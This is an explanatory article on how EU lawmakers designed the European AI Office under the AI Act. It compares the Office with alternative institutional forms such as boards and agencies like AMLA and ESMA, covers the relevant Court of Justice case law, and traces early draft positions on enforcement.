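# How legislators design supranational AI oversight bodies: the EU AI Office and its alternatives

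## What does a legislature decide when it creates an AI oversight body?

An AI oversight body is a public organisation that monitors the companies that build and sell artificial intelligence. Some enforce laws, and others test AI models and advise governments. Nearly all belong to one country, but the European AI Office serves all 27 member states of the European Union (EU). It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and carries out the Commission's tasks under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence.

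National lawmakers who set up an authority can rely on existing institutions, such as a civil service to staff it and courts that already review similar decisions. Lawmakers who write for several countries have to settle more of these arrangements in the law itself, and their governments may disagree about how much power to transfer from the national level.

### How the EU makes a law that binds 27 countries

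A supranational authority holds some of the powers of its member states, transferred by treaty, so its decisions directly bind people and companies in those states. In an intergovernmental organisation, states only cooperate, and a decision usually has no domestic effect until each government acts on it. The OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, lists the Office under a heading that covers both kinds of body. Legally, the Office is supranational, because the Commission can fine a company under the AI Act without waiting for any national ministry.

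The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *How does EU legislation come about* explains that a regulation applies directly throughout the EU, while a directive sets a goal and leaves each country to pass its own law to reach it. The AI Act is a regulation, so companies face the same text in every member state, but a shared text does not determine who enforces it. Member states enforce most EU law themselves, so an office in Brussels with its own powers is an exception that its supporters have to justify.

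The Commission drafts and proposes the law. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the national governments, then each examine the proposal and may amend it. According to the Council's *The ordinary legislative procedure*, national experts go through the technical points, ambassadors take the sensitive ones, and the Council may then adopt a "general approach", which gives Parliament an indication of the governments' likely position. In Parliament, a committee prepares the position, and one member, the rapporteur, leads the negotiations. The law passes once Parliament and the Council have approved an identical text.

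Parliament and the Council usually agree on the text of an EU law in trilogues, closed negotiations that also include the Commission. The EU treaties don't mention trilogues, but Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing for Parliament, counts 973 of them between 2019 and 2024. The institutions completed 415 laws in that period, 118 of them without a trilogue, so the rest took a little over three meetings each on average. The negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and a fourth for the compromise. In a case that Del Monte cites, the EU's General Court remarked on "the absence of detailed and uniform minutes". Researchers who want to know why an oversight body took a particular shape can therefore compare the earlier drafts with the final law, but they seldom have a full record of the bargaining in between.

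The AI Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act and widened the AI Office's supervision, went through all these steps in about eight months. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) is dated 19 November 2025. Parliament adopted amendments in March 2026, and the negotiators reached a political agreement on 7 May (European Commission, *European AI Office*). Parliament's formal position of 16 June already matched the final law because Parliament and the Council had agreed the text beforehand (European Parliament, 2026). The Council's decision followed on 29 June (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The AI Act itself took more than three years. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024 (Springlex's online copy of the Act, 2024).

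### The AI Act in outline

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems, meaning usable products or services such as a program that sorts job applications. In *AI Act*, the European Commission sorts them into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk systems, which include software for marking exams or scoring borrowers, must meet detailed requirements before they go on sale. For chatbots and artificial images, the main duty is to make sure people can tell when they are dealing with a machine or its output. Most other systems carry little or no risk and few duties. These rules and their enforcement resemble the EU's older law on toys or lifts. Each country names at least one market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products on its market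 obey EU law, although the AI Omnibus has moved oversight of some AI systems to the AI Office.

The other rules concern general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many products. ChatGPT is an AI system built on such models. The first draft did not cover these models, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a scholarly introduction to the Act, and legislators added them as generative AI spread. A provider, the company that puts a model on the market, must document how it trained and tested the model, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Only the Commission may enforce these duties, and it entrusts the work to the AI Office. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later,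 according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. The legal definition, which the European Commission reproduces in *Article 3*, sets three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model into the products and services that depend on it. A frontier model's ability to break into computer networks could qualify, but a biased hiring tool at one employer would not.

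Capabilities are hard to measure, so the legislators used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its provider used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, to train it (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The provider of a model in this category must test it, including by simulated attack, reduce the systemic risks it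 finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion.

Whoever enforces this arrangement has to keep judging whether the "most advanced" standard and the computing threshold still cover the same models, which takes engineers as well as lawyers. The standard rises each time a company releases a better model, while the threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it.

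### Regulators and safety institutes

A regulator can compel companies to act. The Commission, for example, may demand documents from a model provider, evaluate the model, order corrections, restrict the model's sale and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, dates the Office's first formal demands for information to 24 August 2026. A company can be fined just for giving misleading information in response to such a demand.

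An AI safety institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without any power to regulate. Its findings may lead a company to delay a release or a minister to propose a law, but the institute generally cannot penalise a company that declines to hand over a model. Companies may find it easier to accept an institute as a technical partner because it cannot punish them. The AI Office does some of the work of both a regulator and a safety institute. It enforces rules, develops methods for testing models and, according to the OECD, represents the Commission in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

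### Five choices for the drafter

The mandate sets which companies and products the new body covers, what it must do about them, and what powers it has. Drafters can give one body tasks that conflict. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) tasked the Office with both investigating breaches of the rules on models and supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI.

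Drafters also choose the body's legal form. A body with legal personality, such as one of the EU's decentralised agencies, can hire, contract and be sued in its own name, while a department cannot. The AI Office is part of the Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, and references to it in the AI Act are legally references to the Commission.

Independence means freedom from instructions, and drafters must specify whose instructions they mean. They may want to shield officials from ministers, the companies under supervision, or colleagues in the same institution with other aims. The AI Act's provisions on this are uneven. National authorities must act "independently, impartially and without bias", and members of the scientific panel may not take instructions from anyone, but Article 64, on the AI Office, contains no such clause. The EU treaties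 require the Commission as a whole to be independent of governments, but within the Commission the Office follows the ordinary internal procedures and its department's annual management plan.

A legislature also decides how to staff and fund the body. It can fix a budget, let the body charge fees, or leave the amount to the annual budget process. The AI Office began with officials from its own department and money from an existing EU programme, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Article 64 requires that the Office receive "adequate resources" but gives no figure, and the EU's budget procedure still determines the amount.

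The last choice, the relation to national authorities, hardly arises for a purely national regulator. Drafters have to divide the cases, decide who must inform whom, and say what happens when a national authority does nothing. For example, if one company builds a chatbot on another company's model, a market surveillance authority will normally check the chatbot while the AI Office checks the model. This division depends on both the national authorities and the AI Office being ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, according to a briefing by Parliament's researchers that 高 cites.

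Drafters can add a forum where national and supranational authorities meet. Under the AI Act, this is the AI Board, which has one representative per member state, helps coordinate the national authorities and advises the Commission. The AI Office runs the Board's secretariat and attends without a vote. How the chair is chosen is also a design choice. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Board endorsed new rules on 18 November 2026 under which it will elect a chair for a two-year term.

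### Timeline of the AI Office

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | Council adopts its general approach |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its amendments, including Parliament's proposed AI Office |
| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Act |
| 24 January 2024 | Commission decides to establish the AI Office |
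| 21 February 2024 | That decision enters into force |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament votes for the AI Act |
| 21 May 2024 | Council approves the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers begin to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the AI Omnibus |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach political agreement on the AI Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | AI Omnibus enters into force |
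| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers over model providers begin |
| 24 August 2026 | AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 18 November 2026 | AI Board endorses rules for an elected chair |
| 2 December 2026 | Ninth ban in the AI Act begins to apply |

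## What legal forms can a supranational body take, and what does each allow?

EU drafters have five main legal forms to choose from. National authorities can meet as a board, with or without legal personality. Parliament and the Council can create a decentralised agency by legislation. The Commission can set up an executive agency to run a spending programme, or give the work to one of its own departments. The choice affects who appoints the head of the body, who may give that person orders, and whether the body can fine a company.

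### The five forms

The AI Board has no legal personality. Governments can tell their representatives what position to take, and the board cannot fine anyone. A board like this needs little preparation. The AI Board held its first official meeting on 10 September 2024, less than six weeks after the AI Act entered into force.

The European Data Protection Board brings together the heads of the national data protection authorities. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data, gives it legal personality and forbids it to take instructions from anyone. When national authorities disagree about a cross-border case, the board can settle the dispute by a vote, and the authority in charge must follow the result. The board cannot fine companies itself, but in 2023 it required the Irish authority to fine Meta for sending personal data to the United States. The Irish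 authority set the amount at €1.2 billion. The members elect their chair for five years, and another EU body, the European Data Protection Supervisor, provides the secretariat.

An executive agency manages EU programmes on the Commission's behalf. The European Research Council Executive Agency, for example, handles applications and payments for research grants. The Commission appoints the director, supervises the work and can close the agency. Under the Council's 2003 regulation on executive agencies, the Commission may not give them tasks that require discretion in turning political choices into action. An executive agency could therefore administer grants for AI research, but it would be poorly suited to investigating AI companies.

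A decentralised agency has its own staff, budget and management board. The board typically consists of national representatives and Commission officials, and it appoints the executive director. Parliament and the Council have to agree on a host city as well as the founding law, which determines whether the agency can impose fines. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) can fine the credit rating agencies it supervises, whereas ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was set up to give advice.

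The AI Office is a Commission department, so it needs no separate seat, and the Commission could create it by its own decision. The head of the Office answers to a director-general and, above the director-general, to a commissioner. The Commission as a whole decides on fines under the AI Act.

| Form and example | Who appoints its head | Who can instruct it | Can it fine companies? | Who pays | Time to set up |
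|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of national authorities (AI Board) | Members elect the chair | Each government instructs its own representative | No | Governments pay their representatives; the Commission provides the secretariat | Weeks, once the law is in force |
| Board with legal personality (European Data Protection Board) | Members elect the chair | Nobody | No, but it can bind the national authority that does | EU budget | Two years from the adoption of the GDPR |
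| Decentralised agency (anti-money-laundering authority) | Council, after a Commission proposal and Parliament's approval | Nobody | Yes, if its founding law allows it | EU budget and fees from financial firms | Almost three years to pass the law, then about three and a half until direct supervision |
| Executive agency (European Research Council Executive Agency) | Commission | Commission | No | EU budget | Months, by Commission decision |
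| Commission department (AI Office) | Commission | Commission | Yes, through a Commission decision | EU budget | Four weeks from decision to legal existence, longer to recruit |

Drafters can also combine these forms. *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) compares a Commission department, an agency, and a hybrid in which a department works with one or several agencies. The paper favours the hybrid because this form balances the Commission's control against the agencies' distance from it. It also mentions that the EU could add AI to an existing agency's tasks, which would avoid the search for a host city. According to research it cites, most decentralised agencies keep strong ties to the Commission department they regard as their parent. An agency may therefore be less independent in practice than the table suggests.

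### How much discretion can the EU delegate?

The legal limit on what an agency may do goes back to a dispute about scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, wanted to control scrap prices, so companies that used scrap had to pay into a fund that evened out the prices of imported and domestic scrap. Two private-law organisations ran the scheme and calculated what each company owed. Two Italian sister companies named Meroni failed to pay, and the High Authority issued enforceable demands against them in October 1956 (Patrin, 2021, *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*). The companies went to court, complaining that nobody had properly explained how the organisations had calculated the sum. The High Authority replied that it had delegated the task and so did not have to give full reasons itself.

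In its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the Court of Justice annulled the demands for contributions. If the High Authority had calculated the contributions itself, it would have had to give reasons and publish its data, so it could not delegate that power to others without the same duties.

The judges then went beyond the parties' arguments and set a general rule. An institution may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if a court can check their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace the institution's, which would be "an actual transfer of responsibility". Under this rule, an outside body could apply a published formula to a company's scrap purchases, but it could not decide what economic policy the formula should serve.

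The Court justified the rule by the balance of powers between the institutions, which it saw as a guarantee for the companies subject to the treaty. *Institutional balance*, an entry in EUR-Lex's glossary, cites this judgment as the origin of the principle that each institution must stay within the powers the treaties give it.

This part of the judgment might easily have been different. Patrin, who read the case files in the Court's archives, found that the judges raised the issue of institutional balance on their own initiative. Advocate General Roemer, the Court's independent adviser, would have allowed delegation as long as the companies kept full legal protection. If the Court had adopted only his reasoning, later drafters would have had to ensure judicial review but would have had less reason to worry about how much discretion they delegated.

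### Can the internal-market article support an agency?

Drafters also need an article in the EU treaties that allows them to create the body. In 2004 Parliament and the Council established ENISA under Article 95 of the treaty then in force, now Article 114. That article allows them to adopt measures that bring national laws closer together for the internal market. The United Kingdom asked the Court to annul the ENISA regulation, although it did not object to the agency's tasks and accepted that the agency served a desirable purpose. It wanted the legislators to use Article 308, which required a unanimous Council vote and so would have given each government a veto.

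In the Court of Justice of the European Union case *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland v European Parliament* (2006), the UK argued that a measure harmonises national law only if the member states could achieve the same result by all passing identical laws at the same time. A regulation whose main purpose was to create an EU agency would fail this test, because no set of national laws can create one. The UK added that the advice of ENISA, the agency in dispute, was not binding and might increase the differences between national laws. The European Parliament called the agency a form of "low-intensity approximation" that helped national authorities apply existing directives in similar ways.

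The Court sided with Parliament and the Council. It held that the legislators may choose the method of harmonisation, especially in technically complex fields, and may create a body to help implement harmonised rules. The body's tasks must be "closely linked" to the subject of the harmonising laws. ENISA met this condition because several directives already contained rules on network security. The technology was also complex and changing quickly, so the legislators could foresee that countries would apply those directives differently. The judges also noted that the regulation established ENISA for only five years and required an evaluation before any extension.

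ENISA could only advise, and the judgment referred to "non-binding supporting and framework measures". The Court therefore left open whether Article 95 could also be the legal basis for an agency that gives orders to companies.

### The 2014 judgment on ESMA

The Court answered that question in a case about short selling, the practice of selling shares one does not own in the hope of profiting when the price falls. After the financial crisis, the EU gave ESMA the power to restrict or prohibit short selling in an emergency, with binding effect in the member states. The UK challenged this power in May 2012, arguing that it gave ESMA a large political discretion that Article 114 did not allow the legislators to confer. Advocate General Jääskinen recommended annulment because, in his view, the emergency powers went beyond harmonisation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General’s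 Opinion in Case C-270/12*, 2013).

The Court of Justice of the European Union nevertheless dismissed the whole action in January 2014. Its press release, *Judgment in Case C-270/12* (2014), lists the restrictions that persuaded the judges. ESMA could act only if a threat to financial markets or to the stability of the financial system had cross-border implications, and national authorities had either not acted or not dealt with the threat adequately. ESMA had to consider whether its measure would address the threat, and it had to avoid disproportionate harm to the markets. It also had to consult the EU's board for systemic financial risk, notify the national authorities and review each measure at least every three months. The Commission could specify in more detail what counted as a threat. The judges concluded that the legislators had defined the powers precisely and that courts could review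 their use.

The Court also rejected the argument that the treaties allow legislators to delegate rule-making only to the Commission. Articles 290 and 291 describe how the Commission may supplement or implement a law. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU* (2014) explains that the Court did not consider these articles exhaustive, since other parts of the treaties presuppose that agencies can adopt binding acts. On Article 114, the Court held that where general rules alone are not enough to keep a market unified, legislators may also provide for decisions about individual products or companies.

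Lawyers disagree about how much of *Meroni* still applies after the Court's 2014 ESMA judgment. *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) says that lawyers had previously concluded that the EU could give agencies no discretionary powers at all. *A Judicial Re-Thinking on the Delegation of Powers to European Agencies* (2019) argues that the Court made the doctrine more flexible and abandoned *Romano*, a 1981 judgment that had denied agencies the power to adopt acts with the force of law. Patrin, by contrast, writes that the Court reaffirmed *Meroni* and merely found that ESMA's powers complied with it.

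The restrictions on ESMA support both readings. Deciding whether falling share prices threaten the stability of the financial system requires judgment that a formula cannot replace. The Court relaxed the old limit by allowing an agency to make this judgment. But it did so only after checking each condition, so drafters still cannot give an agency a general instruction to act as it sees fit.

### AMLA, a case where legislators chose an agency

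In July 2021, three months after it proposed the AI Act, the Commission proposed a new EU authority, known as AMLA, to combat money laundering and terrorist financing. Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on both laws in December 2023, accepting a decentralised agency for money laundering and a Commission department for AI.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1620* (2024), AMLA's founding law, justifies central supervision by citing weaknesses exposed by the EU's heavy reliance on member states to apply its rules against money laundering. Criminal money crosses borders, but national supervisors followed different practices. The legislators based the whole regulation on Article 114, the article at issue in the ENISA and ESMA cases.

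National authorities still do most anti-money-laundering supervision. *Tasks, Powers and Structures of the New EU Authority for Anti-Money Laundering*, an overview in the European criminal law journal eucrim, describes three ways a financial firm can come under the direct supervision of the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA). First, AMLA selects high-risk firms active in at least six member states, up to 40 in the first round. Second, a national supervisor can ask AMLA to take over supervision of a firm in exceptional circumstances. Third, if a national supervisor fails to deal with serious breaches, AMLA can ask the Commission to transfer supervision of the firm to it.

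The regulation's preamble explains that taking over supervision of a firm without a request from the national supervisor requires a discretionary decision. The Commission therefore makes the decision, and AMLA must justify its request and state how long it needs, up to three years with a possible extension. This follows the logic of *Meroni*, with the agency applying its expertise to individual firms and a treaty institution taking the step that involves the widest discretion. Rule-making is divided in a similar way, as AMLA drafts technical standards, which become binding when the Commission adopts them.

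Once AMLA supervises a firm, it can demand documents, inspect offices, order corrections, restrict the firm's business and require it to remove managers. It can also fine the firm. For serious, repeated or systematic breaches of certain duties, such as checking customers' identities, in two or more member states, the basic fine can reach €2 million or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. AMLA then adjusts that amount for aggravating or mitigating circumstances. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

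AMLA has two boards because the legislators did not want the same people to write general rules and decide individual cases. The General Board consists of the heads of national authorities and approves draft standards and guidelines. A smaller Executive Board of the Chair and five independent full-time members makes decisions about individual firms. The General Board can give an opinion on these decisions, and the Executive Board must explain in writing if it departs from that opinion. A Commission representative votes in the Executive Board on the budget, the work programme and other administrative matters, but not on decisions against a firm.

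The Commission draws up a shortlist of at least two candidates for Chair and proposes one, Parliament approves the proposal, and the Council appoints the Chair by qualified majority. The Chair serves four years, renewable once, and may not take instructions from any EU institution, government or private body. Only the Council can remove the Chair, and only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job. A firm that objects to a supervisory decision can first go to a review board of five outside experts, which has two months to give an opinion. The Executive Board must take the opinion into account, but it may adopt the same decision again.

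Setting up this independent authority takes several years. The regulation entered into force on 26 June 2024 and has generally applied since 1 July 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1620* (2024). Parliament approved the first Chair on 18 December 2024, two weeks after the Commission's proposal (European Parliament's *Appointment of the Chair of the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA)* (2024)). AMLA is due to select its first firms in 2027 and begin supervising them in 2028. By then it expects to have more than 430 staff, with over 200 working on direct supervision, or at least five for each firm in the first round.

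The gap between the AI Office and AMLA in starting work is smaller than their founding dates suggest. The Office existed within weeks, but enforcement of the rules on models began only two years after the AI Act entered into force. AMLA will need about three and a half years from the entry into force of its own regulation. The agency form may account for part of the difference, since AMLA had to find premises, appoint two boards and recruit a much larger staff. But it also has to develop a common method for rating the risk of financial firms before it can select any for supervision.

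### Would an AI agency with power to fine have been lawful?

The Court has never ruled on an AI agency, but its judgments would probably have allowed one. Article 114 is the smaller difficulty, because the AI Act already rests mainly on that article and harmonises national rules. An agency that applied the Act would therefore have had tasks closely linked to a harmonising law. AI is also at least as complex and fast-moving as network security was in 2004. The ESMA judgment allows an agency to make decisions against individual companies, and AMLA's founding law relies on Article 114 to create an agency that can impose fines.

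The limit on discretion affects the Commission's powers under the AI Act differently. The power to fine a company for withholding documents or giving misleading answers would be easy to delegate, because the duty is specific, the law caps the fine, and a court can check whether the company complied. Drafters would probably have added a schedule of basic amounts, as they did for AMLA.

It is harder to decide whether a provider has done enough to reduce a systemic risk, because there is no accepted measure of how safe a frontier model must be. The agency would have to weigh technical evidence and reach a judgment. ESMA makes a similar judgment when it assesses a threat to financial stability, and the Court accepted this because the law set conditions on it. An AI agency would have needed similar conditions, such as a list of factors to consider, a duty to consult the scientific panel and a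 right for the provider to be heard.

An order to withdraw a widely used model from the EU market would carry the greatest legal risk. Thousands of businesses might depend on the model, so the decision would involve economic policy as well as safety. ESMA's bans were temporary and a last resort, whereas a withdrawal could be permanent. Drafters could have reduced the risk by limiting the agency to short suspensions, or by copying AMLA's arrangement and letting the agency propose a withdrawal for the Commission to decide. The Commission would also have had to keep the power to change the computing threshold for systemic risk, because the AI Act provides for such changes through delegated acts, which Article 290 reserves for the Commission.

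The law therefore did not force negotiators to place the AI Office inside the Commission in 2023, but it did give them a practical reason to hesitate to create a separate agency. Novelli and colleagues expect wealthy model providers to use legal challenges to delay the stricter duties. If an agency had imposed the first large fine, the company could have challenged the delegation of powers to the agency as well as the findings, and a court might have taken years to settle the point. The Commission avoids this problem because it uses its own powers.

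### Stix's framework for a European AI agency

Shortly after the Commission proposed the AI Act, Stix (2021) wrote about new AI institutions in *Foundations for the Future* and considered a European AI agency likely within ten years. Stix argues that early choices about such institutions deserve care because institutions are hard to change once they exist and governments tend to fall back on them in a crisis. The paper groups those choices under purpose, geography and capacity.

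Stix describes four possible roles, or purposes, for an institution. One is the coordinator, which brings together the work of others. As a coordinator, a European AI agency would have the 27 member states as its founding members and would help their authorities apply the AI Act consistently. Stix warns that such an agency could take on too much and react slowly, and recommends that it avoid work the Commission already does. Stix also counts the European Data Protection Board as a coordinator, but that board can overrule a national authority, so coordinators can have very different powers.

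An analyser collects evidence and draws conclusions from it. Stix suggests that an agency of this type could notice that safety assessments of a certain kind of AI system were taking too long and recommend that the EU approve more assessors. It could also serve as an observatory that tracks and forecasts AI progress. Its independence would depend partly on who commissions the work, since a ministry that chooses the question can unintentionally limit what the agency concludes.

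A developer body writes proposals that policymakers are likely to adopt. In Stix's example, an agency independent of the Commission and the member states would look for new technologies that belong on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Stix would give it a mandate that outlasts election cycles. Under the treaties, the agency could only propose additions, because the Commission amends the list by delegated act.

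An investigator checks whether companies, governments or other organisations follow the rules. A European version could examine the private bodies that certify AI systems and make sure they all apply equally high standards. Stix regards access to information as decisive, because an investigator with a legal right to internal records can achieve much more than one that relies on published documents or the goodwill of those it investigates. Stix leaves open whether the investigator should also impose penalties, and explicitly excludes enforcement bodies from the paper's scope.

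Real institutions mix these roles. When Parliament's lead negotiators proposed an AI Office with its own legal personality, DIGITAL SME's *The case for an EU AI Agency* welcomed the idea on behalf of small technology companies. The association wanted the agency to issue binding decisions on technical standards, and also to train national authorities and help small firms find funding. Stix sees advantages in combining roles, such as less time lost between separate organisations, but expects a large institution to adapt more slowly than a network of small ones.

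The Court's judgments matter more for some roles than for others. An agency that coordinates or analyses resembles ENISA, and its legal basis has been secure since 2006. An investigator that can compel companies to hand over records needs detailed limits on its powers, like those the Court examined in the ESMA case. Stix's framework helps drafters decide what a body should do, but it gives little guidance on the powers most likely to be challenged in court.

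Geography covers who the members are and how far the institution's authority extends. For an EU agency, the treaties largely settle both points. On geography, Stix worries mainly about wider bodies, in which a group of mostly Western countries might set the direction and leave others to follow.

Capacity covers equipment and people. Stix argues that an AI institution should be able to run some of its own tests, because otherwise it may have to rely entirely on companies to learn what the technology can do. Outside experts can help, but the permanent staff must know enough to ask them useful questions. Stix also expects member countries to want their nationals among the staff, which can conflict with hiring for technical skill.

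Creating an agency would not by itself have made specialists easier to hire. AMLA is independent of the Commission, but its founding law places its staff under the EU's general Staff Regulations and the conditions for other EU employees. An AI agency on the same model would have hired engineers under much the same employment rules as the AI Office.

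## Who was to enforce the AI Act in the first drafts?

The Commission, the Council and Parliament all initially left enforcement against companies to national authorities. Waem and Demircan (2023) observe in *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues* that none of the three wanted the EU itself to enforce the Act. The institutions disagreed about the body that would coordinate the national authorities, particularly who would control it and whether it would have its own staff and legal personality.

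### Parliament's 2020 resolution

In February 2017 Parliament asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. The first draft of a new resolution in 2020 repeated the call, but several members objected, and not only conservatives. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, proposed deleting the sentence, according to *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)* on Parltrack, a website that follows members' work. Adrián Vázquez Lázara, a Spanish liberal, proposed examining whether an existing EU body could do the job, in an amendment that Parltrack dates to 29 May 2020.

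The text that Parliament adopted on 20 October 2020, by 559 votes to 44 with 88 abstentions, no longer included the agency. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), each country would instead name an independent public body to assess high-risk AI and issue a European certificate to technologies that passed. The Commission "and/or" other EU bodies would coordinate this work.

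The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) named the cybersecurity agency ENISA, the European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Ombudsman as examples of suitable bodies. None of them supervised AI companies. The Supervisor checks how EU institutions handle personal data, and the Ombudsman investigates complaints about those institutions. Each would have needed a new mandate and new specialists, so using an existing body would have saved less than it seemed to. The report acknowledged that any European body given this task would need money and staff, but left the Commission to find a solution.

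The committee also suggested a centre of expertise where researchers, companies and consumer organisations could exchange knowledge. It wanted binding guidelines on how national authorities assess compliance, so that certificates from different countries would mean the same thing.

### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The European Commission also chose national enforcement. The *Explanatory Memorandum* to its proposal describes a system "building on already existing structures" in the member states, with a European Artificial Intelligence Board to help the states cooperate. Each state could decide how to organise its own market surveillance.

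In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission compared options ranging from a voluntary label to mandatory requirements for all AI systems. It preferred binding rules for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It estimated that each country would need 1 to 25 full-time staff for supervision, depending on its existing authorities. That is 27 to 675 people across the 27 countries. The low end would make sense only if existing inspectors could take on most of the work.

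Each member state would name a national supervisory authority to oversee how the Act was applied and to represent the country on the board. This authority would normally also carry out market surveillance, with exceptions that Gross (2021) explained in *Proposal for AI Act*, a Commission presentation to national officials. Authorities that already supervised banks or certain products would also check the AI in them. For AI used by the police or border guards, a country could choose its data protection authority or the body that already supervised those services. Market surveillance authorities could inspect a provider's training data and, if they needed it to assess compliance, the source code.

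The procedure for an AI system that broke the rules shows how the Commission divided the work. Suppose the French authority found that a program for sorting job applications did not comply. It would order the company to correct the program or take it off the market. If the company failed to act in time, the authority could ban the program in France and would then notify the Commission and the other countries. They would have three months to object. If nobody did, the ban would count as justified and the other countries would have to restrict the program too. If a country objected, or the Commission thought the ban contrary to EU law, the Commission would have up to nine months from the notification to decide whether the ban was justified. France would have to lift the ban if the Commission found it unjustified. Otherwise, all countries would have to enforce it.

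The Commission therefore had a binding power from the start, but could use it only after a national authority had acted. If the French authority and the other 26 all ignored the program, the Commission had nothing to decide under these articles. This was a serious weakness because the law's enforcement depended on authorities with perhaps a handful of staff.

The board could not make up for inactive authorities. It was to consist of the heads of the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, and to advise and assist the Commission. It could issue opinions on technical standards or on guidance for setting fines, and it could help countries share good practice. The Commission would chair the board, call its meetings, prepare the agenda and have to consent to its rules of procedure. Gross told the national officials that the Commission also planned an expert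 group that was not in the proposal.

### Who should control the board?

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor criticised the Commission's role in a joint opinion of June 2021. They argued that a European AI body had to be free of political influence, and that a board led by the Commission would not be. They asked for the AI board to have more autonomy and the right to act on its own initiative. They also wanted countries to appoint data protection authorities as their national AI supervisors. They had an interest in the outcome, because their own members would then have filled the AI board.

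Parliament later cited the joint opinion at the start of its amendments. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023), a side-by-side comparison of the drafts, shows no such citation in the Council's text. But the Council did agree that the Commission had too much control, and it gave much of that control to the member states.

Under the Council's general approach of December 2022, the board would have one representative per member state. The European Data Protection Supervisor would become an observer. A national representative would chair the meetings, and the Commission would attend without a vote. Members would adopt their rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority and no longer need the Commission's consent. Waem and Demircan conclude that the Council kept the name of the Commission's board but rewrote the provisions to strengthen the member states.

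The Council's version made the board more independent of the Commission but tied it more closely to governments. Under the Commission's proposal, a country's seat belonged to the head of its supervisory authority. The Council let the government choose its representative, who could come from a ministry. The board still could not investigate a company or overrule a national authority, and Waem and Demircan describe it as a place for member states to consult each other.

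### Parliament's proposed AI Office

Parliament's two lead negotiators, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoș Tudorache, wanted to replace the board with an AI Office. DIGITAL SME dates the idea to November but gives no year. It must have been 2022, because the two took on the bill at the end of 2021 and Parliament adopted its position in June 2023.

The MEPs' first version gave the office one significant power over national authorities. If authorities seriously disagreed about which of them was responsible for a case, the office would have three months to issue a binding decision, according to Competition Policy International's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU’s AI Rulebook*, which summarises a report by the news outlet Euractiv. The office would also train national officials, and it could propose changes to the Act's definition of AI.

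Parliament adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its text replaced the power to settle such disputes with a task of mediating them (European Parliament, 2023). Parliament's proposed AI Office had most of the features of a decentralised agency. Article 56 made it an independent EU body with legal personality and fixed its seat in Brussels, which would have avoided a contest between countries to host it.

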